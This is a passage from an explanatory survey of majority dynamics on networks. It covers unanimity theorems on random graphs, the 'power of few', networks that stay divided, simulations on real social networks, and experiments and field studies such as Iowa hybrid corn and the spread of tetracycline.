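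A halfway position is closer to each extreme than the extremes are to each other. Suppose N is at distance one half from both 0 and 1, and an agent has three neighbours at 0, three at 1 and one at N. Without counting its own belief, the agent's total distance from its neighbours is 3.5 at either extreme and 3 at N, so it chooses N even though only one neighbour is there. Under the 2019 rule it would choose 0 or 1.

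The results of Chierichetti and colleagues cover such midpoints, so updating still stops, and if α is at most one half, some best profile is still an equilibrium. Auletta and colleagues' NP-hardness proof does not cover them, because it treats N as unrelated to the other two opinions.

Neighbours do not count an agent that stays silent. According to *Opinion Dynamics: Statistical Physics and Beyond* (Starnini, Baumann, Galla and colleagues, 2025), Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that hidden opinions can set off a spiral of silence, in which people suppress their views in public. Each person who falls silent makes their view look rarer, which can silence others who share it. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) adds this to the averaging model by giving each agent an opinion and a state, either speaking or silent.

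In *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), two groups with fixed opinions decide whether to speak, and speaking has a cost. Depending on the network and the cost, both groups speak, only one does, or neither does. A group whose members are outnumbered everywhere can still speak if the other group is silent.

The theorems about a third opinion do not extend to silence. In the network of seven, d leaves 0 only because c and g pull it towards N, and silent neighbours could not do that. The proof that updating stops still works when agents can stay silent. Suppose a speaker gains one for each neighbour who declares the same preference, loses one for each who declares the other, and loses one half for speaking, while a silent agent gets zero. When agents update one at a time, each move raises the number of agreeing links, minus the number of disagreeing links, minus half the number of speakers,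 by exactly the mover's gain, so the updating must stop.

The process may stop at a quite different profile, though. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, adding a third opinion that nobody holds changes nothing. But if agents can be silent, the two middle agents no longer find it worth speaking, since each has one neighbour who agrees and one who disagrees. Suppose the second agent falls silent. The first now has nobody to agree with and falls silent too. The second then hears only the third agent, so it declares 1, and the first follows. All four end at 1, or at 0 if the third agent had fallen silent first. The two joined triangles stay divided, because each agent in them has more neighbours who agree than disagree.

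## What happens from random starting preferences

A carefully chosen starting profile can make a minority win on almost every network. When starting preferences are set by coin tosses, the outcome depends mainly on how agents are linked. The initial majority almost always converts everyone on networks with enough links spread at random, but both preferences usually survive where agents have few neighbours or form tight groups. Agents in this section update simultaneously unless stated otherwise.

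### How a small lead grows

When *n* agents' starting preferences are set by coin tosses, one preference typically leads by about √*n*, which is 1,000 in a population of a million. Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014) argued in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* that this lead should grow by a factor of about √(*np*) in every round on the random graph G(*n*,*p*), where each agent has about *np* neighbours.

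Suppose 1 leads by *L* agents. On average, an agent has about *pL* more neighbours at 1 than at 0, but because its neighbours are random, the difference typically varies by about √(*np*) in either direction. The lead therefore raises the agent's chance of adopting 1 by an amount roughly proportional to *pL*/√(*np*). Over all *n* agents, this gives a new lead of about *L*√(*np*).

With a million agents and *p* = *n*^(−0.6), or about 0.00025, each agent has about 251 neighbours. Each of the first two rounds multiplies the lead by about the square root of 251, or 16, so a starting lead of 1,000 becomes about 16,000 after one round and 250,000 after two. The camps then have about 625,000 and 375,000 agents, and a typical agent has about 157 neighbours in the larger camp and 94 in the smaller. That margin of 63 is about four times the usual chance variation, so almost everyone should join the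 larger camp in the third round, and the rest in the fourth.

This estimate is rough because it leaves out constant factors and treats the preferences as randomly reshuffled among the agents before each round. The reshuffling assumption is accurate in the first round but not in the second, because by then an agent's neighbours have responded to the agent itself. In the example, an agent is one of about 251 votes for each of its neighbours, so each neighbour has a 52.5% chance of matching the agent's starting preference after the first round. Over 251 neighbours, this adds about 13 to the margin in favour of that preference, almost as much as the chance variation of 16. As long as the lead is small, about 79% of agents therefore hold their starting preference after two rounds. A proof has to show that the lead keeps growing despite this.

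### From the conjecture to a theorem

Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that the final split would be close to even if the average number of neighbours stays bounded as *n* grows. They also conjectured that nearly everyone would end up in agreement if that average grows without limit, however slowly.

Taken literally, the two halves of the prediction can't both be true. If every fixed average led to an even split in large enough networks, we could let the average grow so slowly with *n* that the split stayed close to even, which the second half rules out. Kim and Tran (2022), in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*, describe the prediction in a way that avoids this conflict. In their version, a large enough fixed average keeps the share of dissenters below any small level we choose.

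Most later work concerns the second half. Benjamini and colleagues themselves proved that if *p* is at least a large constant times *n*^(−1/2), everyone agrees after four rounds with probability at least 0.4. Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai (2020), in *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics*, improved 0.4 to any probability below 1. In their proof, the first two rounds bring all but a small share of the agents to the preference that led at the start, and the next two convert the rest.

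Chakraborti, Kim and colleagues (2021) extended the result to sparser networks in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*. Kim and Tran extended it to still sparser ones, and Jaffe's *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs* (2025) removed a logarithmic factor from Kim and Tran's condition. In September 2026, Goel and Sah, in a paper also titled *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, proved unanimity whenever the average number of neighbours is at least some fixed positive power of *n*.

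| Result | *p* must be at least of order | Rounds to unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Fountoulakis and colleagues | *n*^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | *n*^(−3/5) log *n* | 6 |
| Kim and Tran | *n*^(−2/3) (log *n*)^(2/3) | Bounded |
| Jaffe | *n*^(−2/3) | Bounded |
| Goel and Sah | *n*^(−1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0 | At most of order 1/ε |

The exponents 1/2 and 2/3 come from the number of rounds that a proof follows in detail. Kim and Tran divide the process into a slow expansion, when the lead is still small, and a landslide, which begins once the lead is a large multiple of √(*n*/*p*). The hard part is proving that the lead grows that large. Once it does, it shifts the balance of preferences among a typical agent's neighbours by more than chance does, and the larger camp wins regardless of which agents belong to it.

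After *k* rounds, the estimated lead is √*n* × (*np*)^(*k*/2), which reaches √(*n*/*p*) if *p* is at least *n*^(−*k*/(*k*+1)). Following one round is enough for *p* down to *n*^(−1/2), two rounds for *p* down to *n*^(−2/3), and three would be enough for *p* down to *n*^(−3/4). In the example with a million agents, √(*n*/*p*) is about 63,000, and the estimated lead reaches this after two rounds but not after one.

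Goel and Sah found a way to follow any fixed number of rounds by grouping agents according to their full history of declarations. After three rounds, each history contains four declarations, including the starting one, so there are 16 groups. An agent's next declaration depends only on how many neighbours it has in each group. They therefore reveal only those numbers and leave the rest of the network random, so they can repeat the step. They show that the leading preference gains agents in every group, so no losses offset these gains. Once the lead is large, the smaller camp shrinks by a factor of order *np* per round until it disappears.

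For *p* of order *n*^(−θ), with θ between 1/2 and 1, they prove that everyone agrees by day

2⌊1/(1 − θ)⌋ + 3,

with probability tending to 1. The brackets mean rounding down, and day 1 is the starting profile. With θ = 0.6, 1/(1 − θ) is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, so the limit is day 7, or six rounds of updating. The heuristic suggested four. The theorem holds for all sufficiently large *n* but does not specify how large, so it doesn't guarantee the result for exactly a million agents. Goel and Sah also prove a version that covers every *p* from *n*^(−θ) up to 1 at once, with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean.

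The original conjecture is still open for networks in which the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, such as (log *n*)². Full unanimity needs an average of more than about log *n* neighbours, which is 14 for a million agents. Below that, the network is likely to contain small separate pieces, and a piece that starts in agreement never changes. Near-unanimity is still possible there, and the original conjecture is only about near-unanimity.

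### When one option pays more

Unanimity is much easier to reach if the two options are not equally attractive. In *Best Response Dynamics on Random Graphs*, Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2020) study games with two options in which all players choose their best responses simultaneously. If agreeing on one option gives a higher payoff than agreeing on the other, the largest connected part of the network can reach unanimity even when the average number of neighbours is below log *n*. When the average is somewhat above log *n*, one round is enough.

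When the threshold is below one half, an agent can choose 1 even if most of its neighbours don't. Suppose an agent with 251 neighbours prefers 1 as soon as more than 40% of them declare it. It then needs 101 neighbours at 1. If fair coin tosses set the starting preferences, it has about 125, with a standard deviation of about 8, so about 99.9% of such agents choose 1 in the first round. Under majority rule, the threshold is at the average, so the outcome depends on a small chance lead.

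The same paper shows that contrarians on networks with *p* at least a large multiple of *n*^(−1/2) also all declare the same preference within four rounds, and then all switch together in every round. Ties aside, swapping the labels 0 and 1 in every second round turns contrarian updating into majority updating, so the theorem for conformists also applies to contrarians.

### How small a lead can be

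On dense random networks, a camp is likely to win even with a lead much smaller than √*n*. In one setup, the population starts evenly split, and a few agents chosen at random from one camp defect to the other before the network is drawn. Linh Tran and Van Vu found in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019) that if *p* is fixed, a constant number of defectors gives their new camp a high probability of winning, however large the population. They called this the power of few. According to Kim and Tran, six defectors are enough to win with probability 0.99 when *p* is 1/2. Later papers lowered the number to three for a probability of at least 0.6, and then to one.

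If six agents switch sides in an evenly split network of a million, the larger side leads by 12. Each agent is linked to about half of the others, so it sees on average six more neighbours on the larger side, while chance moves this difference by about 500. The lead therefore raises each agent's probability of joining the larger side by only about half a percentage point. Across a million agents, however, that produces an expected lead of about 9,600 after one round, with a chance variation of about 1,000, and later rounds are very unlikely to reverse a lead of that size.

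On sparser networks each defector reaches fewer agents, so more are needed. Tran and Vu proved in *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* (2023) that 10/*p* defectors are enough if agents average somewhat more than log *n* neighbours. In the example with 251 neighbours, this is about 40,000 defectors, or a starting split of 54% to 46%. Kim and Tran improved on this bound, as did Jaffe.

Tran and Vu conjectured that the right number is of order 1/√*p*, or about 63 times an unknown constant in the example. With fewer, the expected lead after one round would be smaller than the variation due to chance. Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney have confirmed the conjecture only for very dense networks.

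The six defectors are ordinary agents in a population that is otherwise split almost exactly evenly, and any other six would have had the same effect. The results therefore do not mean that six particular people can control a population.

### Recovering a correct majority

Suppose now that one of the two preferences is correct, and that each agent independently has a 60% chance of starting with it. In a large population, the correct preference would almost certainly win an immediate vote. Mossel and colleagues ask whether it would still win if agents first spent some rounds adopting the majority preference among their neighbours.

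On a star with a thousand leaves, every leaf holds the centre's starting preference after one round, so a vote at that point is wrong 40% of the time, however many leaves there are. After two rounds, every leaf holds the majority preference the centre adopted from them in the first round, and the vote is almost certainly right.

The trouble is that the centre has a role nobody else has. Mossel and colleagues say that two agents have the same social type if some symmetry of the network exchanges them, so that an unlabelled drawing would not reveal which was which. A star has one centre and a thousand interchangeable leaves, so its smallest type has one member. Let *m* be the size of the smallest type, and let each agent start with the correct preference with probability (1 + δ)/2. They prove that a majority vote is correct with probability at least

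1 − *C* exp(−*C* δ log *m* / log(1/δ)),

where *C* is a positive constant that does not depend on the network. The chance of an error therefore falls at least as fast as some power of *m*, and the bound is the same however many rounds the agents update before voting. On a ring, all agents have the same type, so large rings vote correctly.

Large types are sufficient but not necessary, since most random graphs have no symmetries and still usually amplify the initial majority. But some condition is needed, because in Berger's networks 18 agents can convert the whole network, however large it is. If each agent independently starts out right with probability 0.6, all 18 start out wrong with probability 0.4¹⁸, about 7 in 100 million. That probability is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the population grows, whereas the probability that an immediate vote is wrong does.

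A correct vote is also a weaker outcome than correct unanimity, because a small, tightly linked group can keep the wrong answer forever without changing the result of the vote. To rule out such groups, Mossel and colleagues use expanders, networks in which the number of links between any two large groups is close to what random linking would produce. If everyone in an expander has *d* neighbours, the number of links between groups of sizes *b* and *b*′ differs from *bb*′*d*/*n* by at most λ√(*bb*′), where λ is a number computed from the network's table of links. The smaller λ is compared with *d*, the more evenly the links are spread.

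This inequality limits how many agents can remain in the minority. Let *b* be the size of the minority now and *b*′ its size after the next round. Everyone in the new minority must have at least *d*/2 neighbours in the old one, so there are at least *b*′*d*/2 links between the two groups. The inequality allows at most *bb*′*d*/*n* + λ√(*bb*′). Comparing the two gives

*b*′ ≤ *b* × (λ/*d*)² / (1/2 − *b*/*n*)².

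If the majority leads by at least (4λ/*d*)*n*, then 1/2 − *b*/*n* is at least 2λ/*d*, so the minority shrinks to at most a quarter of its size in one round. This increases the majority's lead, so the minority keeps shrinking until everyone agrees. Fountoulakis and colleagues credit this condition to Zehmakan, whose related theorem was discussed earlier.

On a random network where everyone has 400 neighbours, λ is about 40, so the required lead is 40% of the population, or a 70–30 split. The minority then falls from 30% to at most 7.5% in one round and to about 0.4% in the next. This guarantee holds however the two camps are arranged, even if an opponent who knows the network chooses the arrangement.

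When starting preferences are random, a smaller advantage is enough. Mossel and colleagues prove unanimity if λ/*d* is at most 3/16 and each agent starts with the correct preference with probability at least 1/2 + *c*/√*d*, for a suitable constant *c*. On random regular networks, the first condition requires about 114 neighbours per agent, so even a well-connected network fails it if each agent has only a few neighbours.

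### Networks that stay divided

Benjamini and colleagues proved that large random networks where everyone has four neighbours almost never become unanimous when each agent starts at 1 with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

These two limits come from loops. When everyone has four neighbours, any loop is a cohesive set, so a loop whose agents all start at 1 stays at 1. A search that moves only through agents at 1 reaches each agent by one link and has three others to try. If each of those leads to another agent at 1 with probability above 1/3, the search can continue along more than one link on average. The agents at 1 then form a huge connected group, which contains loops. If the probability is also below 2/3, the agents at 0 form such a group too, and neither preference can disappear.

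On a ring, where two neighbours who agree never change, fair coin tosses fix three quarters of the agents from the start. If each agent starts at 1 with probability *s*, Zehmakan shows in *Random Majority Opinion Diffusion* that the final share at 1 on a large ring is close to

(2*s*² − *s*³)/(1 − *s* + *s*²).

On a ring, a starting share of 60% for the correct option grows to about 66%. A majority vote would therefore pick the correct option, but the group never comes close to unanimity.

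Trees also stay divided. Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii (2025), in *Majority dynamics on finite trees*, consider a tree whose outer ends are all equally far from the centre. Agents at the ends have one neighbour, and all others have three. Each agent next to the ends has two end agents as neighbours. If these three start with the same preference, none of them ever changes, because two of the inner agent's three neighbours always agree with it. With 20 levels below the centre, the tree has about three million agents and 786,432 such trios. If fair coin tosses set the starting preferences, on average about 98,000 trios stay at 0 forever and as many stay at 1.

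From a random start, the number of rounds the tree takes to settle is very likely to be between a quarter and a third of its diameter, the number of links between its two most distant agents. The tree in the example has a diameter of 40, so it should settle in roughly 10 to 13 rounds, compared with 37 from the worst start. By contrast, on a ring with many thousands of agents, the worst start takes hundreds of times longer than a typical one.

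On infinite trees, a carefully chosen start can prevent agents from ever settling, but a random start almost never does. Benjamini and colleagues' 2014 paper proves that if everyone has *d* neighbours, an agent's preference differs from what it was two rounds before in at most 2*d* rounds on average. The 2025 paper adds that on an infinite tree where everyone has three neighbours, an agent has a better than even chance of holding its starting preference in every even-numbered round.

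On networks with few neighbours per agent, an agent's final preference seems to depend mostly on the starting preferences of the agents near it. Tamuz and Tessler show that this can preserve information, so that on a large family of such networks, someone who sees the final preferences can still work out which option was correct, even though the agents never agree on it.

Sparse versions of G(*n*,*p*) are harder to classify. Benjamini and colleagues prove that if the average number of neighbours is fixed, there is a round by which almost all agents have begun to repeat their preferences every two rounds, with the population still split almost evenly. The near-even split may be temporary, because a small share of agents have not yet settled into this pattern and, on a very large network, one side's lead may not have had time to grow.

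Out and Zehmakan simulated such networks with a million agents. The population ended almost evenly split when agents had an average of 8 neighbours or fewer, and almost unanimous when the average was 12 or more. They present this as support for the conjecture. The result supports Kim and Tran's version, in which a large enough fixed average is sufficient for near-unanimity, but counts against the claim that every fixed average leads to an even split. A simulation at one size cannot show where the boundary would lie on much larger networks.

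### Why random starts miss the divided profiles

We saw that dense random networks have balanced stable splits, yet random starts on them almost always lead to unanimity.

Building a stable split requires looking at the network and putting each agent on the side where most of its neighbours are, whereas random preferences are assigned without regard to the links. Goel and Sah's theorem covers any starting profile, random or not, that has a lead of about √*n* and is chosen before the links are drawn.

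A random start is very unlikely to be one of these stable splits. On G(*n*,½) there are roughly 1.22ⁿ of them on average, out of 2ⁿ profiles. For 100 agents, that is about one profile in 3 × 10²¹. Unstable starts may also lead to a stable split, and there could be a great many of them, but the theorems imply that their share of all starts tends to zero as *n* grows.

After fair coin tosses, about half of the agents are unhappy, and under simultaneous updating they all switch in the first round. The profile can therefore move far from its starting point even when a stable profile is nearby. One-at-a-time updating changes the profile more gradually, and the unanimity theorems above do not cover it.

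### Simulations on real networks

Real social networks are sparse, and a person's friends are often friends with each other. No theorem about random starts covers such networks, so simulations are the main evidence. Out and Zehmakan's runs on four sites, mentioned earlier for their settling times, also show how the population splits.

| Network | Users | Links | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
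| YouTube | 1,138,499 | 2,990,443 | 5 |
| Slashdot | 82,168 | 582,533 | 14 |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 1,342,310 | 33 |
| Facebook (New Orleans) | 63,731 | 817,090 | 26 |

Each user started at 1 independently with the same probability, which varied between 0 and 1 across tests. The same tests were run on artificial networks with matching numbers of users and links. On Slashdot and its artificial counterparts, the process always ended in fewer than 30 rounds.

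The final split depended on the kind of network. On the random graph G(*n*,*p*) and on random regular networks, whichever preference was more likely at the start took over completely. The same happened on preferential attachment networks, which grow by adding agents who tend to link to agents that already have many links. On the Slashdot network, the less popular preference could survive even when it started well below half.

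Small cohesive sets that happen to start in agreement can prevent unanimity without affecting the majority. Suppose only 30% of users start at 0. A cohesive set of four users then starts entirely at 0 with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. In a network with 10,000 separate sets of this kind, about 81 would start at 0 and never leave it.

The artificial networks suggest the same conclusion. Preferential attachment produces a few agents with very many links but little clustering, meaning that two neighbours of the same agent are seldom linked. Hyperbolic random graphs have both highly connected agents and clustering, and on them, as on Slashdot, the smaller camp could survive. Clustering therefore seems to matter more than highly connected agents, though the two models also differ in other ways.

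The result changed when Out and Zehmakan gave each Slashdot user about 14 extra random links, doubling the average number. The larger camp took over again, and did so faster. Zehmakan's experiments on rings show that where the new links go matters more than how many there are. From the slowest starting preferences, a ring of 10,000 agents takes 4,999 rounds to settle. If each agent is also linked to two randomly chosen others, the process takes fewer than 25 rounds. Linking each agent instead to the two agents two places away adds as many links but shortens the process only slightly.

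The simulations of real networks rest on some doubtful assumptions. The Slashdot data link users to people they tagged as foes as well as friends, so the simulated users try to agree with both. The independent starting preferences probably make groups that start in agreement too rare, and so make unanimity look too likely. Four networks can't show how other networks would behave, but they do show that results for G(*n*,*p*) don't carry over to every network of the same size and density.

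Out and Zehmakan also tested whether the users with the most links could decide the outcome. They started these users at 1 and everyone else at 0. On Facebook, the top 0.4%, about 255 people, brought more than half of the network to 1 when their neighbours counted each of their declarations 16 times, instead of once as in plain majority rule. Chen Avin and colleagues had earlier found that a similarly weighted group of 0.15% could win on YouTube. On preferential attachment networks, small groups needed far greater weight to win.

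They propose two defences, which they describe as relatively easy for individuals to adopt. The first is for everyone to add random links, which raises the share of Facebook users needed to win from 0.4% to 10%. But in the test, each user got about 820 random links, when the average user had 26 to begin with. The second is for people to be more reluctant to switch, which raises the share to 33%. But in that test, users switched only when about 97% of the weighted opinion around them was against their own.

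## Whether people behave this way: experiments and field records

The theorems describe agents who always follow the majority of their neighbours. Whether people do this is a separate question from whether groups reach the profiles the theory predicts, because a group can become unanimous or stay divided for reasons outside the model.

### Paying people to agree

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) had 36 University of Pennsylvania students play 81 one-minute games in a single session. A computer placed each student at random in a network with about 101 links, so students had five or six neighbours on average. They chose red or blue and could change colour at any time. They saw their neighbours' current colours, the links among those neighbours and how many other neighbours each had, but not the rest of the network.

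The students earned money only if all 36 showed the same colour before the minute was up. Some earned more if that colour was red, and others if it was blue. Students earned $1.25 for their preferred colour and $0.75 for the other, or $1.50 and $0.50 if their preference was strong.

These payoffs differ from those of the majority game, because a student who matches every neighbour still earns nothing if someone elsewhere in the network keeps a different colour. Matching one's neighbours helps only indirectly, since their colours are the best available clue to which colour the whole group will settle on.

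The group reached unanimity in 55 of the 81 games, or 68%, after an average of 44 seconds.

| Who preferred which colour | How the network formed | Games that reached unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps of 18 | Links at random | 11 of 27 |
| Two camps of 18 | Preferential attachment | 20 of 27 |
| A well-connected minority against the rest | Preferential attachment | 24 of 27 |

When most links ran between the two equal camps, 14 of 18 games succeeded. When most links ran within the camps, or when links within and between camps were balanced, 17 of 36 succeeded. This fits the theory, because camps with mostly internal links are likely to be cohesive sets.

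A failed game had not necessarily reached a stable profile, though. Successful games took nearly three quarters of the time allowed, so some failed games may just have run out of time. Failures usually came from disagreement between groups rather than from lone holdouts. Students who had defied all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds prevented agreement in only five of the 26 failures.

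In the games with a minority, the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most links preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. All 24 successful games ended on the minority's colour. Students in the majority typically began with their own colour and then switched to the other, although no planner controlled the order of moves.

Plain majority rule probably can't explain a result this clean. In the simulations described earlier, small groups on preferential attachment networks needed far more than equal weight to win. The students seem to have given some neighbours extra weight. In a survey afterwards, 27 of 36 mentioned following well-connected neighbours, or holding out longer when they had many neighbours themselves. The display may have encouraged this by showing how many neighbours each neighbour had. The 24 wins all came from one group of students, so they are weaker evidence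 than wins by 24 separate groups would be.

The students also went against the local majority on purpose. Twenty-four said they had started with the colour that paid them more. Those who spent more time showing their preferred colour against a majority of their neighbours tended to earn more over the session (correlation 0.43). But everyone often accepted the other colour, and even the highest earner did so in 27 of the 55 successful games.

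Strength of preference also mattered. When one side had strong preferences and the other mild ones, 22 of 27 games succeeded, and the side that cared more won 18 of them. When both sides had strong preferences, only 14 of 27 succeeded. Majority dynamics does not represent such differences, though the model with private beliefs does.

Kearns and colleagues reproduced some of the group's behaviour by simulating agents that pick each colour with probability proportional to its payoff multiplied by the share of neighbours showing it. Suppose blue pays an agent $1.50 and red pays $0.50, and two of its five neighbours show blue while three show red. Blue scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and red scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent picks blue two times in three, whereas under majority rule it would always pick red. The times that simulated groups took to agree had a correlation of 0.60 with the students'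 times, which is good for so simple a rule but is little evidence of how any one student chose.

The experiment therefore tests equal weighting, and the students' own accounts are evidence against it. The experiment doesn't test the tie rule, because the analysis doesn't separate choices made at a tie from other choices. It also doesn't test forced choice, because the game offered only two colours.

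### How often people make mistakes

In the majority game, following the majority is a best response. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks and found that 96% of decisions were best responses to the others' current choices. People deviated from the best response less often when deviating would cost them more, and some people deviated more than others. Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations clustered at particular times or in particular parts of the network.

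This strongly supports the rule when people have a direct reason to match their neighbours. The figure needs careful interpretation, because once neighbours agree, simply repeating one's last choice counts as a best response. At an exact tie in the majority game, both options are best responses, so a count of best responses can't show whether people keep their current choice or choose at random.

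Even rare mistakes matter for the theory, because a stable profile is permanent only if nobody makes one. Suppose that one of the two triangles joined by a single link is at 0 and the other is at 1. A member of the first triangle who has no outside link then switches to 1 by mistake. The member of that triangle with the outside link now has two neighbours at 1 and one at 0. If that member moves next, it switches to 1, the third member follows, and all six agree.

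If the member at the joining link makes the mistake instead, the other two members are only tied, so they stay at 0. The first mistake, which can end the division, leaves the person who makes it with two fewer agreeing neighbours, while the second leaves them with only one fewer. If people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more agreeing neighbours, as they were in the experiment, divided profiles should last longer than if all mistakes were equally likely, though still not forever.

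### Following the majority or reasoning about it

People who want to find the correct option have a reason to look beyond their neighbours' latest declarations. A Bayesian agent also remembers earlier declarations and uses probability theory to infer what each one reveals. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested whether people behave more like Bayesian agents or like agents who follow the majority.

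Researchers ran 95 sessions with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 50 sessions with 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. In each session, seven people played on three different networks. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held five blue and two yellow. The researchers picked a bag at random and gave each subject a private signal of its main colour, which was right with probability 5/7. Everyone then guessed which bag it was, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

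Subjects had a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of all their neighbours' earlier guesses. They earned 100 rupees in India, or 100 pesos in Mexico, if their guess was correct in one randomly chosen round, plus a participation fee. Agreeing with neighbours earned them nothing in itself, so the experiment concerns the informational reason for conforming rather than the payoff reason studied in the coordination games.

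The majority rule in this study counts the agent's own last guess as one vote, and the agent keeps that guess in a tie. This is the same as majority dynamics when the agent has an even number of neighbours, but when the number is odd, one more neighbour must disagree before the agent switches. An agent with three neighbours, for example, switches only if all three disagree with it, and an agent with one neighbour never switches.

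Under both theories, an agent in the second round should follow the majority of the first guesses it knows about. Subjects in both countries did so about 87% of the time. Later rounds can distinguish between the theories. Suppose agent A is linked to B and to all of B's other neighbours. After the first round, A learns nothing new from B's guesses, because A has already seen everything B has seen. If A is Bayesian, it will therefore ignore B from then on. B should copy A, who knows at least as much, provided B expects A to reason carefully too.

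Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for four departures from Bayesian reasoning.

| What subjects did | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive set stayed on a wrong guess when Bayesian agents would have changed | 94.6% of 74 cases | 30.3% of 33 |
| Failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw | 82.9% of 140 | 54.5% of 112 |
| Responded to a neighbour whose guesses held nothing new | 93.1% of 159 | 61.4% of 57 |
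| Had enough information to know the majority of the signals, but changed their guess when majority rule said to | 94.5% of 73 | 60.0% of 35 |

If everyone were Bayesian and expected the others to be, all four figures would be zero. Under majority rule, the first would be 100%. The villagers came close to majority rule on every test, and the students fell between the two models. A statistical model that allows for both types estimates the share of Bayesian agents at 10% in India (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% in Mexico (standard error 18 points). The Indian result is therefore compatible with no Bayesian agents, and the Mexican one with anything from a small minority to a large majority.

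The first row of the table is the most direct test of the prediction that a cohesive set of people who agree will keep agreeing. In the Indian sessions, they almost always did. This could matter outside the laboratory, because when Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the rule on 75 real village networks, an average of 20% to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer.

Forgetting cannot explain the villagers' behaviour, because they had the earlier guesses in front of them. They seem to have made little use of this record, which is what majority dynamics assumes. They also kept responding to neighbours whom a Bayesian agent would have ignored, which fits equal weighting better than the students' accounts in Pennsylvania do. This experiment also left the tie rule untested, since the experimenters chose networks on which ties would be rare. Subjects had to guess in every round, so they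 could not answer that they didn't know.

The students in Mexico were more educated than the villagers, which may explain why more of them reasoned like Bayesian agents, but the two groups differed in many other ways. Network size may also matter. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv in which people in networks of three behaved like Bayesian agents. The reasoning becomes much harder with more people. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that fitting a model in which agents also allow for one another's mistakes would take a computer 4.5 hours for three agents and about 377 million years for seven.

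### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The farmers and physicians used as examples in the theory come from two well-known field studies. In 1942 the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station funded the sociologist Bryce Ryan to find out how hybrid seed corn had spread. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, he assigned his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers in two communities, Scranton and Grand Junction. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* reports that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that almost all Iowa farmers were using it a little over ten years later. Some farmers had adopted it ten years or more before others.

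The farmers recalled first hearing of the seed from salesmen, but said neighbours had done most to persuade them. Many were describing decisions they had made years earlier, so these accounts are suggestive at best.

Hybrid corn spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few farmers remained to adopt it. Influence between neighbours can produce this S-shaped curve, because each new user makes others more likely to follow. But the curve can also arise without influence. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the example of a product whose price falls steadily. If a few people will pay a high price, most will pay a middling one, and a few will pay only a low one, then sales follow an S-shaped curve even if no buyer knows what the others are doing.

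Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, explains the corn record with much less reliance on neighbours' influence. He argues that hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and that a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture better explains the early adoptions. Henry Wallace, who directed the campaign as Secretary of Agriculture, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. More farmers then adopted hybrid seed because one variety had withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 well. Sutch argues that imitation contributed only to the later spread, alongside improvements in the seed.

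Majority dynamics fits the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa poorly. Hybrid seed covered 0.7% of the state's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943. If farmers had followed the majority of their neighbours, such a small minority of adopters would normally have disappeared or stayed within a few cohesive groups. More plausibly, farmers followed a rule with a lower threshold and switched once a few neighbours had done well with the new seed.

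According to Sutch, adoption also tended to be irreversible, because farmers could not save and replant hybrid seed and had bought tractors and fertiliser tanks to go with it. The record therefore can't show whether people switch back when most of their neighbours disagree, as majority dynamics requires.

### Tetracycline and its advertising

The other study is *Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. They used prescription records to find out when 125 physicians in four small Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. The physicians also named up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The study became a standard example of a product spreading through a social network, but Burt (1987) reanalysed the data in *Social Contagion and Innovation*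 and concluded that influence between physicians was not the main cause of tetracycline's spread.

Van den Bulte and Lilien pointed out that earlier analyses had left out marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, and its salesmen also visited physicians. Physicians who adopted the drug in the same months might have been responding to the same advertising.

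To test this, they estimated each physician's chance of adopting in a given month from personal characteristics and from the share of relevant colleagues who had already adopted. They measured this exposure in four ways. Two used the physicians' direct ties, and two used colleagues in similar network positions, whom a physician might see as rivals. Without advertising in the model, all four measures had a significant effect, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a physician with the greatest possible exposure as for one with none. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving less weight to older advertisements, none of the four effects remained significant, and two became negative.

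This shows that the original evidence for influence was weak, but it doesn't rule out influence. The advertising measure was the same for every physician in a given month and rose along with adoption among colleagues, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so the two effects are hard to separate with data on 121 physicians. A later analysis of the same data, which allowed for conditions shared by physicians in the same city and month, found that the network did contribute to adoption and described the advertising result as misleading.

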